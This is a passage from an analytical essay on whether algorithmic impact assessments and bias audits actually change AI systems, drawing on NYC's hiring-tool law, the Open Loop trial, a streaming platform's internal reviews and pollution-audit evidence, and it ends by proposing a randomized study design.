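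The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because a tool needs an audit only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, so two companies can use the same product and only one of them needs an audit. Of the 26 firms that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can count the employers that complied but cannot tell whether the others broke the law or were never covered by it, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses.

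The state comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, later examined how the city enforced the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also found that 75 per cent of their test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

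Lost calls matter because the department relied on complaints to start investigations. More than a year after the law took effect, the department told Columbia News Service that it had received no complaints (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024). An applicant who is rejected or gets no answer usually cannot know whether a program was involved.

The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale, in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), expects the department to enforce the law more aggressively under a new commissioner with a larger budget and more staff. If many more employers publish audits over the next year or two, that will suggest that weak enforcement was partly why so few did before.

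The city's checks on its own AI tools have a similar weakness. In a separate follow-up, the comptroller's office found that the city had begun to assess the tools' risks, but on a "consultative or voluntary basis" (City & State, 2026). The city also relied on its agencies to report which tools they used.

Canada's federal assessments are easier to find, because departments must publish the results. But counting them would not give a compliance rate, because the count would miss any system that a department had wrongly judged to be outside the rules. Departments complete the assessment twice but have to publish only the final results. Readers can see that the system for managing benefit claims scored 30 points, but not whether it scored higher before the team made changes. Publishing both versions would take almost no extra work and would help show whether designs changed between the two assessments.

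### How good are the completed assessments?

DPIAs are harder to study than either of these because EU law does not require organisations to publish them. Outsiders can therefore rarely check Mantelero's finding that DPIAs neglect rights other than data protection.

South Wales Police completed a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before using live facial recognition in public places. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the DPIA was inadequate because it had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights. The court also held that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. A survey of whether police forces had completed DPIAs would still have counted this one as a success.

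*AI Impact Assessment* (Andrade and Kontschieder, 2021) describes a European trial run by Open Loop, a programme that Facebook started and supported. Facebook and a consulting firm wrote an imaginary law on assessing automated decisions, and ten AI companies applied it to one of their own products between September and November 2020. The companies first worked from the legal text alone, then received a playbook with a step-by-step method, a list of values, and examples of harms and mitigations.

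The text was enough for the companies to identify risks and think of mitigations. However, most considered only risks from how the system was built or performed, such as biased data, and overlooked wider effects, such as people relying on it too much. The companies also did poorly at rating the severity of risks and judging residual risk, the two steps an organisation most needs when deciding whether to go ahead. Only half were confident that they could comply from the text alone, and all said they would change their assessment after reading the playbook.

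The trial was a simulation, so no participant had to change or withdraw a product. Facebook also had an interest in the result. The European Commission was preparing the AI Act at the time, and the Open Loop report recommends that lawmakers prescribe a procedure for companies to follow instead of deciding in advance which sectors or uses count as high-risk. The finding about severity and residual risk is easier to trust because it weakens the case for leaving those judgements to companies.

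### Changes to the design

The largest study of assessments of working products comes from an audio-streaming platform that operates in more than 180 countries. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) analysed 107 assessments of the platform's recommendation, personalisation and subscription systems that product teams had identified as high priority. A researcher also interviewed eight employees, including engineers, product leaders and staff who helped teams with the assessments.

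The platform introduced central requirements for its algorithms in 2021. Each product team had a trained representative who helped it fill in a form of more than two dozen questions, such as whether the team had measured unequal outcomes for listeners or creators, what the realistic worst case was, and what the team had already changed. The form was meant to show where a closer technical investigation was needed, so a team could complete it without running new tests.

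The teams described specific problems. One program automatically compiled catalogues only for artists who had released a minimum number of tracks. Recommendations could be less relevant in countries where the service was new and had little data on listeners. Fraud detection could cut off genuine subscribers, and a system that favoured popular artists could make it harder for new ones to earn a living.

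According to Ashar and colleagues, the process led to formal projects that improved recommendations and search, and to better data on the platform's effects. It also led some teams to stop using data the product didn't need, and others to add safeguards against spreading content unintentionally. They add that the findings informed the platform's work on dangerous and deceptive material.

This is better evidence than the Open Loop trial, because the products were real and in use. It is still weak evidence about how often an assessment changes anything. Ashar and colleagues do not say how many of the 107 assessments led to a change, and they had no comparison group of teams that skipped the process. They studied assessments inside the organisation, using employees' written answers and interviews that were also meant to improve the process. A team might also have cut its data to save money even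 without the assessment. No artist or listener reported whether the changes helped.

The obstacles are described in more detail than the successes:

- **No agreed thresholds.** Teams lacked suitable measures of harm, baselines to compare them with, and a level at which they had to act. A team that found less relevant recommendations in one country did not know how large the gap had to be before it counted as a problem.
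- **Inherited systems.** After reorganisations, some teams were responsible for old software that they had not written and did not fully understand. Other systems depended on data from a different team, which had its own priorities.
- **No time set aside.** Teams often lacked the engineers and hours to run the tests that the central guidance called for. Work they had themselves identified as necessary had to compete with other product commitments until the organisation made it a shared priority.

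Telling employees that the assessments were "the right thing to do" did not always motivate them. According to the interviews, specific tasks, recognition from managers and goals that counted in performance reviews worked better. That is plausible, and it suggests a simple test. A company could set thresholds and reserve engineering time for half its teams before they begin, then compare how many of the problems each half fixes.

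Stanford's review of research proposals used a stronger incentive, because researchers got no funding until they had responded to the panel. The streaming platform could have done something similar by not launching a new feature until a mitigation was finished.

### Refused and stopped deployments

New York's law has led some employers to stop using automated tools, apparently to avoid the audit rather than because an audit found discrimination. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. A lawyer told Columbia News Service that he had heard of other employers doing the same.

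Nobody knows whether applicants gained from the stopped deployments. Some of the lawyer's clients in finance worried that they would go back to hiring through alumni associations and word of mouth, which had not produced a diverse workforce. But the law cost these clients money, so they had a reason to complain about it. Someone has to examine what replaces a deployment to know whether stopping it was an improvement, and neither the law nor the studies of it require that.

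In the other known cases, the pressure came from outside the assessment. Sweden's social insurance agency withdrew its fraud scoring, and San José moved its camera project away from lived-in vehicles, only after journalists had reported on them. South Wales Police lost in court after a member of the public sued. The legal duty to assess gave the court a standard to apply, but it had this effect only because of the lawsuit. The force later resumed using facial recognition, after an outside laboratory had tested how accurate the software was for different groups.

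A rule in EU data protection law could stop projects earlier. If a data protection impact assessment shows a high risk that the organisation cannot reduce, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before processing the data. But the organisation rates the remaining risk itself, and a slightly lower rating can remove the duty to consult. The companies in the Open Loop trial had particular trouble rating the remaining risk.

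### Evidence on harm

If bias audits made hiring fairer, the published results should improve from year to year. The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum.

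Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for all audits published up to early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. Just over half (53 per cent) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues, in a smaller, earlier collection, had found only nine ratios that low among 386. The two results differ less than they appear to, because an audit contains many ratios and a single low one places it in the 53 per cent.

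Missing data make even these figures doubtful. In 83 per cent of the audits, the employer did not know the sex or race of some applicants, who were left out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 250 of 500 men and 225 of 500 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all 100 were women, the true ratio depends on how many of them the tool selected:

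- none selected: 225 ÷ 600 = 37.5 per cent, and a ratio of 0.75
- all selected: 325 ÷ 600 = 54.2 per cent, and a ratio of 1.08

Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits that gave enough information. On the extreme assumption that all the missing applicants belonged to one group, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the known ones, the figure was 28 per cent. The gap between the two figures shows how little the audits reveal, though neither assumption is likely to be exactly right.

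Some audits had no clear connection to real applicants. The law allows test data when an employer has too few real records, and in at least one case the auditor used randomly generated scores. Other audits pooled data from several employers, so readers could not tell how the tool treated applicants to the company that published the audit.

Comparing years is even harder. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of their 25 reports from 2023. Some of the later reports appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. Few gave a version number or other details showing whether the tool had changed, and some employers had replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address. The ratios could therefore rise because the tool became fairer, the data changed or fewer bad results were published.

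Some evidence suggests that employers withhold or remove audits with bad results. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may have stopped using the tool. Wright and colleagues also cite interviews in which several auditors described clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have an incentive to withhold low ratios because a violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while publishing a low ratio could help applicants win a discrimination case worth much more. A law that required employers to meet a minimum ratio, or gave them some protection while they fixed a fault, would reduce this incentive.

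Of the AI systems discussed so far, the American care program has the clearest measured improvement. Its new version followed an independent study rather than an assessment by the manufacturer or a hospital, so it provides little evidence about whether a routine assessment would have found the fault.

### What older kinds of review suggest

Environmental impact assessment has been used for more than fifty years. It commonly leads to modest changes, such as rerouting a road or adding a noise barrier, and much less often stops a project from being approved. Part of its effect is invisible, because a developer who expects an assessment may drop the worst option before anybody writes a report. In the United States, opponents can also sue, and judges can delay a project until the agency has assessed it properly.

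AI assessments may well follow the same pattern as environmental ones, with many small changes and few refusals, but they will probably have less effect. A dam needs a permit, and the people who live beside the river can see it coming, whereas a company can usually introduce a scoring program without anybody's permission, and the people it scores may never hear of it. However, software is much cheaper to change after launch than a dam, so a late finding can still be useful if somebody acts on it.

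Research ethics committees can refuse to approve a study, so researchers make the changes they request. But different committees often request different changes to the same study. It is also hard to show how much harm committees prevent, because almost no comparable research goes ahead without review. Their task is simpler than assessing an AI system, which can change every month and affect people who were never asked for consent. A committee reviews one fixed plan and a known group of volunteers who must give consent.

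The most instructive evidence comes from pollution audits of factories. These audits check existing sites, so they are closer to post-market monitoring than to environmental impact assessment. Wright and colleagues cite several studies that found false readings by companies and their auditors. One was an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat by the economist Esther Duflo and others. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers randomly selected a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories in this group then polluted less.

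The experiment tested the effect of making auditors more independent, not whether audits are better than no audits. It is still encouraging because the change in procedure reduced pollution. Pollution is easier to recheck than unfairness, since a second auditor can sample the same chimney. To recheck a hiring tool for unfairness, someone would first have to decide which applicants the employer should have selected.

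### Why cause is hard to show

Comparing organisations that assess their systems with those that don't would probably make assessments look more effective than they are. Organisations that assess voluntarily tend to be the ones that already care about harm and have staff to deal with it. If their systems caused fewer complaints, that might have been true before the assessments. Selection within a company can have the opposite effect. The streaming platform assessed systems that its teams considered important, and those may have had more problems than the rest.

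Much of the evidence also comes from people describing their own work. An engineer who spent two weeks on an assessment may believe it changed the design when the team would have made the same change anyway. Employees also know which answer their managers would like. Records made at the time are better evidence. If a design document from March relies on cost figures, an assessment in April identifies a problem with them, and a design document from May no longer relies on them, there is a fairly strong case that the assessment contributed to the change.

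A company that abandons a product at the planning stage has no reason to announce it, and may prefer that nobody knows it considered the idea. Public counts of stopped systems are therefore too low, perhaps by a lot. Assessments may not explain the missing cases, though, since companies abandon most ideas for reasons of cost or demand. A confidential register, in which organisations recorded each decision to stop and the main reason for it, would help show how many systems are stopped and how often assessments are the cause.

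Measured harm can rise when an assessment works. A hospital that starts comparing miss rates by language will find cases discovered late that it had not noticed before. Its recorded incidents will rise even as its care improves, and a neighbouring hospital that never makes the comparison will appear safer. A fair study therefore needs the same outside team to measure harm in the same way in every organisation, including those that have not begun assessments.

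### A study that could show an effect

A government that wanted to introduce assessments across its agencies could learn whether assessments work by having agencies start at different times. Most governments would have to phase in the requirement anyway, because trained assessors are scarce. The government would put the agencies in random order and have a new group begin every six months until all of them were doing assessments. Agencies still waiting would carry on with their ordinary checks and serve as the comparison.

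The researchers would publish their measures before the first group started, with one for each kind of result:

| Result | Measure fixed in advance | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Completed assessment | Share of new systems with a full assessment before launch | The body running the study, from a list of all systems |
| Changed design | Changes to data, targets or safeguards between the first plan and launch | Reviewers who do not know whether the agency had begun assessments |
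| Refused or stopped deployment | Share of proposed systems that the agency rejected or withdrew, with reasons | A confidential register |
| Less harm | Share of launched systems with a serious fault; wrong decisions in each group of people | An outside team that uses the same tests on every system |

The researchers need the list of all systems because without it they would have the same problem as the students in New York, who could not tell a missing audit from one that the law didn't require. The list should include proposals, because otherwise the study would leave out a system that an agency rejected in the first week.

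The study would have to be large. Suppose one in five new systems normally goes into use with a serious fault, and assessments cut this to one in ten. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 200 systems with assessments and 200 without. Systems from the same agency tend to share staff and suppliers, so the number needed would be higher. Few organisations have that many systems, but a national government, a group of hospital systems or a large technology company might. A study of 40 systems could still measure how often designs change, as long as researchers didn't present it as evidence on harm.

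Staff in the waiting agencies might hear about the new method and copy it, which would make the effect look smaller. An outside tester who found a dangerous fault in a waiting agency's system would have to report it immediately, so that nobody suffered for the sake of the comparison, but the researchers could record the fault as an outcome before telling the agency. The most dangerous systems should not wait, so the results would not apply to them.

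Serious faults are also a proxy for harm, as cost was for illness. For some systems, the outside team could check the real outcomes by investigating a random sample of decisions. For a benefits model, the team would find out which of the flagged people had been honest and how long they had gone without money. This is slow and expensive, so a study may only be able to afford to sample decisions from ten or fifteen systems.

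The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment will be difficult to study in this way, because the duty begins on the same day for every deployer in December 2027. The Commission could run a smaller study before then, when it trials the draft template. If too many deployers volunteer, it could choose participants by lottery within each type of use, country and size of organisation, and ask those not chosen to let the same outside team test their systems too. Because both groups would have volunteered, willingness to take part could not explain a difference between them.
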